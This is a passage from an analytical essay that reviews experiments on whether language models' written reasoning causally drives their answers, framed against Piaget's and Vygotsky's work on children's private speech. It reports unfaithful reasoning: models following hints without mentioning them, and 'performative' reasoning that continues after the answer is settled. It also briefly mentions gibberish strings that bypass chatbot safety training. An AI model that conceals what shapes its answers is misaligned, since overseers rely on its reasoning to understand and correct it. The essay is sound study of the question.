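Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions are due only to limited space and chance. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the probability was close to 0.9 with 16 responses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint only one time in ten would still mention it at least once in 16 independent attempts about 81% of the time, and a user normally reads one response. For the other two kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference in the small models.

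The questions where a model's reasoning omits a cause of its answer may not be the ones where the reasoning goes unused. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the model's initial belief was weak, while answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning occurred mostly when it was strong. If so, the hint studies cannot show that models ignore their reasoning, because a model is easiest to sway on questions where its reasoning can most affect the answer.

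### Cutting the reasoning short

A more direct test is to remove part of the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried this on a model of 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning was short by today's standards, averaging about four sentences. They cut each text off before the first sentence, then after each sentence in turn, and each time asked the model to answer immediately.

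Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. A second test, which put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there, ranked the eight question sets in almost the same order.

Reasoning had little room to improve the model's scores on the science questions. On the easiest set, the model scored 96% both with and without reasoning, whereas on AQuA reasoning raised its score from 28% to 43%. But reasoning could also change answers with little gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting it changed more answers than on any other set except AQuA. Measuring only accuracy would have made the reasoning on LogiQA seem to hardly matter.

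If a model gives the same answer after part of its reasoning is removed, it may still have used that part in the original run, because it may be able to work out the answer again without it. Similarly, a woman who knows a phone number by heart may still read it from a note, even though she could dial correctly without the note. Jia and Mu cite work by Dutta and colleagues in which models followed the written steps and took a shortcut at the same time, with the two routes meeting in the later layers. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models can also recover from errors that researchers put into their reasoning. The text supports the corrected answer in only some of these cases, and the two kinds of recovery seem to involve different mechanisms.

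This reply defends the scaffold reading by weakening its claim. If the model has another way to reach the answer, it did not need the text, though it may have used it. To find out which it used, researchers need a test in which the text and the other method should lead to different answers.

### Replacing one step with another

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) designed such a test. They gave models lists of facts about made-up words, in the form "The r of X is Y", and asked questions that required following two to six of these links in turn. The models had to write the name they reached at each step. Because the words were made up, the models could not know the answers from training.

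They then changed one fact so that the model wrote a different name at that step, and saved its activations for the new name. Next they inserted those activations into the original run where the model had written the original name, leaving the written text unchanged. They counted the model as relying on the step only if it went on to give the exact answer that followed from the new name, so a different answer caused by general disruption did not count.

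For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, 76.9% of the steps passed. Inserting the activations at a random place worked only 11.3% of the time. Using the same method to alter the underlying fact in the prompt worked 83% of the time, which suggests that the written steps carried nearly all the effect the method could detect. For the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% of the steps passed. Most of the steps on this task were therefore not by-products, although the instruction to write out every name may have encouraged the models to rely on them.

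The result also gives the other side some support. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the visible text instead, 88.2% of the edits produced the predicted answer in Qwen3-4B. They conclude that text editing overstates how far models rely on their reasoning, by 11 percentage points overall and by 20 on the shortest problems. A model may just be responding to the edited text. But part of the gap may come from their own method. They replaced activations from one layer upwards, so the layers below still held the original name, and the model could have used it when processing later tokens.

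In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) obtained results more favourable to the by-product reading. They tested 12 models on tasks where the model fills in structured notes before giving a decision, and a fixed rule determines what that decision should be from the notes. In one task, the model marked a chemistry answer by judging whether each item on a list was true and then giving a total score. Changing a two-point item from true to false should lower the score by two. In the other tasks, the notes were answers to sub-questions, a query about a table, or a step-by-step record of what a short program does.

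Somov and colleagues measured how often a model's decision matched its own notes, and how often it matched them both before and after an edit. On three of the four tasks, the second figure was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. The largest drop was from 74% to 16%, for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on the programs.

That model could still see the program, so it could run through the code itself and ignore notes that were now wrong, which was arguably sensible. To see whether the models were just resolving a contradiction, Somov and colleagues told two smaller models to treat the notes as the ultimate truth. On the programs, the result for Qwen-3 8B stayed at 30%. So unless the model also failed to follow the instruction, it wasn't ignoring the notes just because of a sensible guess about which source to trust.

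The gap nearly disappeared, falling below three points in most cases, when the models passed their notes to an external tool that applied the rule for them. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent neglect came from difficulty in applying the rule, such as adding up a score. For the programs, they conclude instead that the models had been bypassing the record and that the tool prevented this. In either case, copying notes into a tool is much easier than reasoning from them. The improvement shows that a system can make its notes matter, but not that the model was using them before.

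### Overwriting the model's internal activity

*Bypassing the Rationale* reports what looks like the clearest case of unused reasoning. Its score compares two drops in the probability of the given answer. *D*ₜ is the drop from overwriting the activations at the reasoning tokens with those from a run without reasoning, and *D*ᵣ is the drop from doing the same to as many random tokens elsewhere. Apart from safeguards for very small values, the score at each layer is

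max(0, *D*ₜ − *D*ᵣ) / (*D*ₜ + *D*ᵣ).

If the two drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.5. On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, the average score across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model trained for reasoning, and 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4. For Qwen3-4B it was exactly zero.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that 76.9% of steps were load-bearing in this same model, Qwen3-4B. The difference in tasks may explain part of the conflict, since the model may have already known the general-knowledge answers but had to look up the made-up words. The measures also differ. A score of zero means only that overwriting the reasoning did no more damage than overwriting other tokens. Those tokens can include the question, so the reasoning could matter a good deal and still score zero.

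A bigger problem is that the models had not written the reasoning. There were only 20 general-knowledge prompts, and they contained facts and sub-questions from the data set, followed by the answer. In a second test, on common misconceptions, the supposed reasoning was only the instruction to think step by step. Almost all the scores were zero, as expected when there is no reasoning to use. A third test, on school word problems, did supply real reasoning, and the scores for 20 problems ranged from zero to 0.87. The method might be useful with better prompts, but these results add little to the case for the by-product reading.

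Li, Damianou and colleagues looked for a difference between rationalisation and computation in Qwen3-4B's reasoning. They tracked an internal signal related to safety while the model reasoned about requests for music playlists, some of them harmful or hateful. They inserted a flawed step halfway through the reasoning. In some cases the signal shifted for several steps afterwards, and in others it soon returned to normal. This fits the idea of two kinds of reasoning, but the researchers had already sorted the cases by whether flawed steps harmed the model's performance, so an internal difference is unsurprising.

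### Text written after the model has settled

A model might need only the first half of its reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore examined reasoning step by step in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open-weight models and seven sets of questions. After each step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They treated the model as committed once this probability passed 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated the answer yet.

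The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches that Li, Yang and colleagues detected, the estimate hardly changed during the step, typically because the model's answer was already settled while the text still presented the question as open. *Reasoning Theater*, by Boppana and colleagues, describes a similar pattern. A probability of 0.3 is a low threshold for commitment, especially on questions with only two possible answers, but the results were similar for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

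Li, Yang and colleagues then tested whether these late steps affected the answer. They replaced the words of one such step with words from a different problem and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Doing the same to a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about two points. The late steps do seem to matter less, but the small drop elsewhere shows that these models can lose almost any single step with little effect on accuracy.

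They also cut the text off at a late step. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The comparison with a nearby step is fairer, because they had chosen the late step where the right answer looked most probable. The advantage was about eight points on logic puzzles and on a task of tracking shuffled objects. There was no advantage on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, where the model may still have been working out the answer.

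One prediction by Li, Yang and colleagues failed. At some steps, the probability of the right answer jumped although the text showed no sign of it. They expected these jumps to mark hidden computation that the model still needed, so that cutting the reasoning there would lower accuracy. Instead, accuracy was 4.6 points higher than after a cut at a nearby step.

They suggested that a jump marks the moment when the model settles on an answer, which would make the text after it unnecessary. To check, they cut the reasoning just before and just after the jump in 73 cases. Compared with a cut elsewhere nearby, cutting before the jump made no significant difference to accuracy (−2.7 points), while cutting after it raised accuracy by 13.7 points. This supports their new explanation, but they proposed it after seeing the first result, and the sample is small. If the model did better when it kept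 the step containing the jump, that step probably contributed something, and the by-product reading applies only to the text after it.

Even the text that seemed to have no effect may serve as a check, which these tests could not detect. Li, Yang and colleagues tracked the probability of the right answer, so the models they counted as committed had mostly settled on a correct one. Checking a correct answer doesn't change it, just as adding up a column a second time doesn't change an accountant's total if the first addition was right. To find out whether the late steps are useful checks, researchers would have to study models that had settled on a wrong answer and see how often further reasoning corrected it.

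On ProsQA, a set of planning problems, models often wrote the answer long after they appeared to have settled on it. Yet they scored close to zero when they had to answer directly, and over 94% with written reasoning. Settling on an answer early in a chain of thought is therefore different from having it before writing anything.

### Which findings bear on Piaget's claim

Piaget claimed that young children do not adapt their talk to a listener, but he did not hold the stronger view that the talk has no effect. The experiments that cut, edit or overwrite a model's reasoning are relevant only to that stronger view, as are the findings about text written after the model has settled on an answer. They measure what the text does for the model, not whether anyone else could follow it. A chain of thought could be unintelligible to every reader and still contain all the intermediate results the model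 needs.

The hint studies come closer to what Piaget described. The boys in Geneva said "he" and "it" without saying who or what they meant, and a model that follows a hint without mentioning it also leaves out something the reader needs. Piaget's explanation, that it did not occur to children that a listener might fail to follow, fits Young's results badly. The models mentioned the hint much more often in their thinking than in their replies, although the reply is the part addressed to a reader. A closer comparison would be a schoolgirl who writes "copied from Anna" in her rough work and leaves it out of the final copy. Training that rewards replies that read like confident explanations could produce the same pattern without any intention to hide the hint.

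Omissions also don't show whether Piaget or Vygotsky was right, because Vygotsky expected private speech to become harder for others to follow as it turned into inner speech. A better test of Piaget's claim would be whether a model writes its reasoning differently when it has reason to expect a reader. *Bypassing the Rationale* includes such a comparison, in which one prompt warned the model that someone would monitor its reasoning. The reasoning changed, but the same prompt also told the model to discuss evaluators and strategy, which could explain the change.

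## Whether the words matter or only the extra tokens

If written reasoning helps only by giving a model more computation, the model may have to write something before it can answer a hard question, but almost any text would do. "Let me add the two prices" would help no more than a row of dots of the same length.

The view that only the extra tokens matter fits neither Piaget's account of children's talk nor Vygotsky's. It holds that the tokens help the model find the answer, which separates it from Piaget's, but it gives their meaning no role, as Vygotsky's does. If it were true of children, nonsense syllables would have served the boy who muttered "It's broken" before painting a broken streetcar just as well.

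### Dots, equations and reasoning that comes too late

Wei and colleagues, who made chain of thought well known with their measurements of Google's PaLM model, also tested why it works. They changed the worked examples in the prompt so that LaMDA, an older Google model, would write only dots before its answer in one version, only an equation in another, and its reasoning after the answer in a third.

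| What LaMDA wrote | Accuracy on school word problems | Accuracy on easier word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |

The dots did not help, which is evidence against the extra-computation explanation. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the dots probably gave LaMDA less extra processing than the reasoning did. The model wrote one dot for each character of the equation that solved the problem, and an equation is usually much shorter than a few sentences of reasoning.

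Equations gave about half the benefit of full reasoning on the easier problems and none on the harder ones. In one harder problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". When it reasoned in words, it worked out that he scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total. Wei and colleagues think the model could not turn the whole question into an equation in one step.

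Putting the reasoning after the answer tests whether seeing examples of reasoning is enough to improve the model's answers. The prompt still contained the reasoning, but LaMDA wrote its own reasoning too late to affect its answer, and the benefit disappeared. This partly answers the objection that asking for reasoning might change the answer before the model writes anything.

### Teaching a model to pause

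LaMDA may have failed to use the dots because nothing in its training had taught it to. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a one-billion-parameter model with a "pause" token that carries no information. They scattered pauses through its pretraining text, then trained it on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer.

The model trained with pauses throughout beat an ordinary one on eight of the nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on a test of finding answers in a passage, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on school word problems. When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only in the later training, fewer tasks improved and the score on word problems fell. A model that had pauses only in early training showed clear gains on just two tasks. So most of the benefit came from the pauses before the answer, not from better early training.

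Pause tokens let a model do more computation in parallel in each layer, but they don't add layers. They can therefore help with a task whose parts are independent, such as adding up fifty separate columns of figures, but not with one where each step needs the result of the step before, as when each column starts with the total of the previous one.

### Why dots help only with parallel work

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a task with many parts that can be worked on separately. The model must say whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, as do their second digits, and dropping the carried 1 leaves zero.

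A list of 12 numbers contains 66 pairs. The model can use one dot to add up one pair and, in the next layer, to check whether some third number completes the sum. No pair's result depends on another's, so the model can process all the dots at once.

Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on this task. With 12 three-digit numbers, the models that had dots reached 100% accuracy. The models that had to answer immediately reached 66%, which is close to guessing, even though they made five times as many passes through the training data.

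The dots would not help in the same way with the cups problem, because a dot cannot record the result of one swap for use in the next. By the earlier theorems, a transformer with dots can solve only problems in TC⁰, while one with a long enough chain of thought can solve some problems outside it.

Training models to use the dots was also difficult. When Pfau and colleagues trained them on dots alone, they did no better than models without dots. They succeeded when half of the training examples spelled out the sum of every pair, a method that can also be carried out with dots. In other runs, the written examples were more like human reasoning, with each step depending on the result of the last. Eight of nine models trained this way failed to use the dots. Since most human writing has this second form, Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit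 from such meaningless tokens, which they called filler.

### Newer models gain something from filler

Tests of commercial models had given similar results. Lanham and colleagues, and Sachan (2023) in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found that models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 generally did no better with filler than without it, though some newer models do.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave 907 fairly easy competition problems to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. When it had to answer immediately, it got 45.2% right. Its score rose to 51.0% when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt, and to 51.2% when the prompt included the problem five times. Rows of dots and mock Latin worked about as well as the numbers.

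With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, the same model got 90.6% right, so filler provided only about an eighth of the benefit. A shortage of tokens does not explain the difference, because the model got 51.5% right when it counted to 1,000 and 50.2% when it counted to 3,000. The benefit of filler levelled off well below 12,000 tokens.

Greenblatt also tested many models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations:

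| Model | Immediate answer | After counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

The gains from repeating the problem are weaker evidence for the extra-computation explanation than the gains from counting. These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a second copy of the problem lets them process the start again using information from the end. The repeated text therefore helps partly because of what it contains. GPT-5.2 gained clearly from repetition but not from counting, and counting made Gemini 3 Pro much worse.

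DeepSeek-V3 did not improve significantly here, but it improved a lot on another task. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave it small systems of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for a value such as 3da − 79. Filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%, and raised that of Kimi K2, another large open-weight model, from 18% to 36%.

This is surprising, because each step in such a problem needs the result of the one before. Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values in DeepSeek-V3's activations. When the model answered immediately, the values appeared in order in successively higher layers. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. So the chain of steps was short enough for the layers to handle, and the dots gave the model more room to carry it out but did not make a longer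 chain possible.

The model also used what it had computed at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took the activations at the dots from one problem and put them into a second problem with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed the model's answer 35% of the time. The model gave the first problem's answer only 6% of the time, so most of the changes came from some kind of damage. But the first problem's answer also rose from about 236th to 15th among the tokens the model found most probable, which general damage would not explain.

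A model can also write its own filler. When told to write dots or count instead of reasoning, Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason, did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%, and counting to 25 raised it to 45.8%.

### Meaningless tokens are not interchangeable

Some kinds of filler help more than others, so the benefit doesn't depend only on the number of extra tokens. Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well when DeepSeek-V3 had to recall a fact and add a number to it, but scrambled numbers or letters left its accuracy about ten points lower. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which would make sense if the model uses it to work on the question.

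*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the choice of filler tokens made a large difference. The large model Qwen3-235B got about 91% of four-digit multiplications right without reasoning. Adding Fibonacci numbers as filler raised this by 1.5 points, while adding the names of animals, fruits or colours lowered it almost to zero. The names may have drawn the model away from the answer format or interfered with the calculation itself. All the fillers helped on a variable-counting task, but none helped on an arithmetic task where the model scored near zero without them.

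*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) gives more favourable evidence for filler, with gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. However, the experiment tried many kinds and amounts of filler, so the largest gain is likely to overstate the typical one.

### Worked examples with invalid reasoning

The experiments that Gaskin cites kept written reasoning in the prompt but made it invalid. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the prompt's worked examples. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one finds that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same answer.

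They gave the prompts to an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and tested it on 800 school word problems:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Reasoning with its steps in a jumbled order | 23.1% |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0% |

The invalid examples kept nearly three-quarters of the gain. But when the model reached a right answer after seeing them, its own steps were almost always valid, which suggests that the examples mainly showed it what kind of thing to write. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) supports this explanation with its finding that invalid examples barely changed the accuracy of two slightly newer models, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

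The bottom row of the table is more informative about the model's own words. After seeing examples about something else, the model wrote irrelevant reasoning in 15 of the 20 cases that Wang and colleagues checked. It did worse than when it gave only an answer, even though it wrote plenty of tokens. We would not expect this if reasoning helped only by adding computation, unless the irrelevant text did more harm than the extra processing did good.

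### Training on the wrong reasoning

Training a model on bad reasoning, so that it writes bad reasoning itself, is a better test. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained such models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning was a trace, or record, of A*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores whichever open cell seems to lie on the shortest route. Since A* has exact rules, a program could check every step the models wrote.

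Valmeekam and colleagues trained one small model on mazes with correct traces. They trained another on the same mazes and solutions, but swapped the traces at random, so that each maze came with the record of a search through some other maze. A third learned from solutions alone. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. The table gives the share of mazes each model solved:

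| Model and type of maze | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small model, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small model, open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, same type as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

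The best evidence for the extra-computation reading is that the small model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet solved as many mazes as the model trained on correct ones. It is hard to argue that its traces held hidden useful results, because Valmeekam and colleagues had assigned the training traces at random, so training on them did not teach the model to make its trace depend on the maze. After further training that rewarded correct paths, it solved 99.5% of the mazes, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces.

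However, the experiment does not show whether the traces helped during training or when the model solved a new maze. Learning to predict searches through any maze may have taught the small model how grids and walls work, which it could then use to find a path. In that case, the benefit would have come from training, and the tokens it wrote before each answer would have done nothing. Replacing the traces with dots, or leaving them out, when the model solves a new maze would test this.

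The results for Qwen3-8B weaken the case further. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that training on swapped traces raised its accuracy far above that of the untrained version, which solved 1.3% of the first type of maze. But training on solutions alone raised accuracy at least as much on these three types of maze, and by 23 points more on the caves. Compared with solutions alone, correct traces added 21 points on the long corridors but lowered accuracy on the caves. A small model that learns only mazes may therefore be a poor guide to models that have learned from ordinary text.

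### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

Several of the same researchers argue more broadly, in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), that people should stop calling the tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that writing the tokens improves performance, but deny that we can rely on the text to mean for the model what it would mean if a person had written it.

They point out that developers train reasoning models with a reward that depends on the final answer, so nothing in that process requires the steps to be valid or even readable. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese. Its developers trained the released version to write more readable text, and Kambhampati and colleagues report that this made its answers less accurate. The "hmm" and "wait a minute" in a model's reasoning may just imitate how people write when they are working something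 out.

They also cite evidence beyond mazes. In a companion study, they trained Llama and Qwen models on question answering, and the models did better when they learned from incorrect steps than from correct ones. In another study, long, rambling traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret. People who could not check the answers became more likely to accept wrong ones when they were shown traces.

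Their argument about the word "aha" is less convincing. They write that a person says it on having a sudden insight, whereas a model has no such internal state to change, and its next forward pass differs only by one more token. But the model computes new activations for every token, and these may encode that it has made a mistake before it writes "aha". The way transformers work does not rule this out, so it has to be tested by measurement.

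Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the tokens might work as additions to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some text *A* such that

P(correct answer | *T* + *A*) > P(correct answer | *T*),

and training may teach the model to write a suitable *A* for each task. The text need not make sense to people, just as some strings of gibberish can make a chatbot ignore its safety training.

Under both this idea and the extra-computation reading, the ordinary meaning of the words doesn't matter. Replacing *A* with a row of dots should preserve the benefit if only the amount of processing counts, but remove it if the model needs a particular *A*, even one that looks like nonsense. Greenblatt's results for Opus 4.5 fit the idea that the model needs a particular *A* better, because filler provided so little of the gain, but they fit the scaffold reading equally well.

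### Where the content has to be right

Written reasoning is unlikely to be interpretable by accident when each step needs the result of the last one, although Kambhampati and colleagues think that any interpretability may be accidental. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used probes to follow the values of variables inside models as they solved multi-step arithmetic problems, and found that each value became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues saw the same thing when they let DeepSeek-V3 write out its systems of equations. When dots replaced the written work, the values were spread across the dots.

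Finding a value just before the model writes it does not prove that the model uses the written value afterwards. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment with made-up words and Prystawski and colleagues' comparison of relevant and irrelevant variables provide better evidence that it does. In both experiments the models had to connect pieces of information, and extra tokens alone could not supply the connection.

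### Relevant and irrelevant talk in people

Studies of children have also compared speech about the task with other speech. In Klein's puzzle study, success was associated with more remarks about the task but not with more irrelevant talk. If talking helped only by giving children more time to think, both kinds of talk should have been linked to success, although this correlation cannot settle the question. The experiment with basketball players is a better comparison. Instructions about the shot helped the players, but encouragement did not.

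Luria's youngest children, who pressed the button whichever word they heard, are the closest parallel to the idea that extra tokens help a model only by giving it more computation. The parallel is imperfect because the sound only triggered an action the children were ready to make and did not help them work anything out.

Filler helps Claude Opus 4.5, but saying irrelevant words usually makes people perform worse. In the suppression studies, the words interfere with inner speech. A model that reads a row of dots still has the whole question available and can compute something at every dot. The experiments also have different baselines. The people could talk to themselves silently before the researchers stopped them, whereas the model was already answering without written reasoning. A closer human test would compare people who must answer immediately with people who must first count aloud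 to ten.

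## Whether written reasoning matters more on harder problems

Vygotsky found that children talked to themselves almost twice as much when he put obstacles in their way. Language models might also write more when a problem is harder, but this alone would not show that the writing helps. The extra length could be a by-product of the difficulty, like the noise an old car makes going uphill. If the scaffold reading is right, what a model writes should affect its answer more on hard problems than on easy ones.

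### How much models write

Reasoning models usually write more on harder questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found this pattern in mathematics and science questions, but also found that when models tried the same question several times, the shorter attempts did better. Both findings can hold because harder questions need more steps, and an unusually long attempt at a given question has often gone wrong.

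*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tests that require working out what other people believe. Wrong answers clustered among the very longest responses, where the models gained little from writing so much. The clustering was clearest on the most complex of the three tests.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, question whether the length of a model's reasoning reflects a problem's difficulty at all. Like Valmeekam and colleagues, they trained a small model on mazes with records of A* searches, using 500,000 examples. They measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* needed to solve it. On new mazes of the same type, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its reasoning roughly followed the difficulty. On mazes built by a very different method, length no longer followed difficulty.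 They also gave the model 100 grids with no walls. It found a valid path in only five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's reasoning depends on how close a problem is to the training data, not on how much computation the problem requires. But an empty grid may be hard for a model that has only seen mazes with walls, and when it fails 95 times out of 100, the length of its reasoning mostly shows how long it went on without finding a solution. The model had also learned to imitate a search record, whereas developers of reasoning models reward right answers. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to treat length as a measure of useful work, but it doesn't contradict the finding that ordinary reasoning models write more on harder questions.

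### Reading the answer before the text gives it away

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early in its reasoning a model has an answer, and whether someone reading the text could tell. They studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and tried to predict each model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning in three ways:

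- They trained a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations.
- They cut the reasoning off and forced the model to answer immediately.
- They gave the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which named the option the first model seemed to be heading for, or said that it couldn't tell.

The easier questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while Gemini could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved more gradually.

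Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. To measure it, they plotted the accuracy of each method against the position in the text, and averaged the difference between the slopes:

performativity = average of |slope of probe's accuracy − slope of Gemini's accuracy|

Suppose that over the whole text the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95, while Gemini's rises from 0.20 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.75, so the performativity is 0.60. If both rose at the same rate, it would be zero. They repeated the calculation with forced answers in place of the probe:

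| Model and questions | Probe against Gemini | Forced answer against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was strongly performative on the easier questions and hardly at all on the harder ones. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was also less performative on the harder questions, but its performativity score there was still about half its score on the easier ones. The probes were trained only on MMLU and were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, which might have affected the comparison. However, the forced answers, which did not depend on a probe, gave much the same result.

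The measure compares slopes, so the score would be zero even if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of Gemini throughout. A score near zero therefore doesn't mean that the text reveals everything. The two sets of questions also differ in more than difficulty, since MMLU mostly tests recall and GPQA-Diamond tends to require several steps. Boppana and colleagues did not test questions that are hard but don't require several steps, such as questions about very obscure facts.

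More importantly, performativity measures whether the text discloses the answer, not whether the text affects that answer. An answer that a probe can read early may still change. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict what a line of Python code would print. The probe's leading prediction was option B, which would be right in an older version of Python, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38 the reasoning turned to how the newer version handles the line, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. If the researchers had stopped the model when the probe's confidence reached 90%, they would have recorded the wrong answer.

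On a question about the term "New World Order", by contrast, the probe's confidence was above 90% before the reasoning started. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

### Stopping early

To test how much of the text the models could do without, Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough and took the probe's answer. They report that this saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In their more detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, it saved 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of the original accuracy on each.

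The gap between 68% and 50% probably understates the effect of difficulty, because the probe had to reach 95% confidence on MMLU but only 80% on GPQA-Diamond. With a 95% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, the model would have stopped later and saved less. Even so, much of the reasoning on hard questions was unnecessary for the answer. This applies only to the text after the stopping point, since the probe's confidence may have depended on the earlier text.

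### "Wait" as a sign of uncertainty

A model's changes of mind may reflect real uncertainty, even if most of its reasoning on easy questions is for show. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every point where DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer throughout, there were 20 such points per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the other responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 53 and 96.

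They conclude that the turning points reflect real uncertainty, and they write in their summary that these occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. "Almost exclusively" is too strong, because the rate in confident responses is still about half the rate in the others. Their selection of confident responses also contributes to the difference, because it excludes any response in which a change of mind lowered the probe's confidence below 90%.

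The turning points could also express uncertainty without helping to resolve it. Timing might help distinguish these possibilities, since a "wait" that regularly came before a shift in the probe's output would be more likely to have caused it. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after the probe's output had shifted, while GPT-OSS-120B seemed to do so before, and the results changed when the researchers looked at longer or shorter stretches of text.

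### The same question for a smaller model

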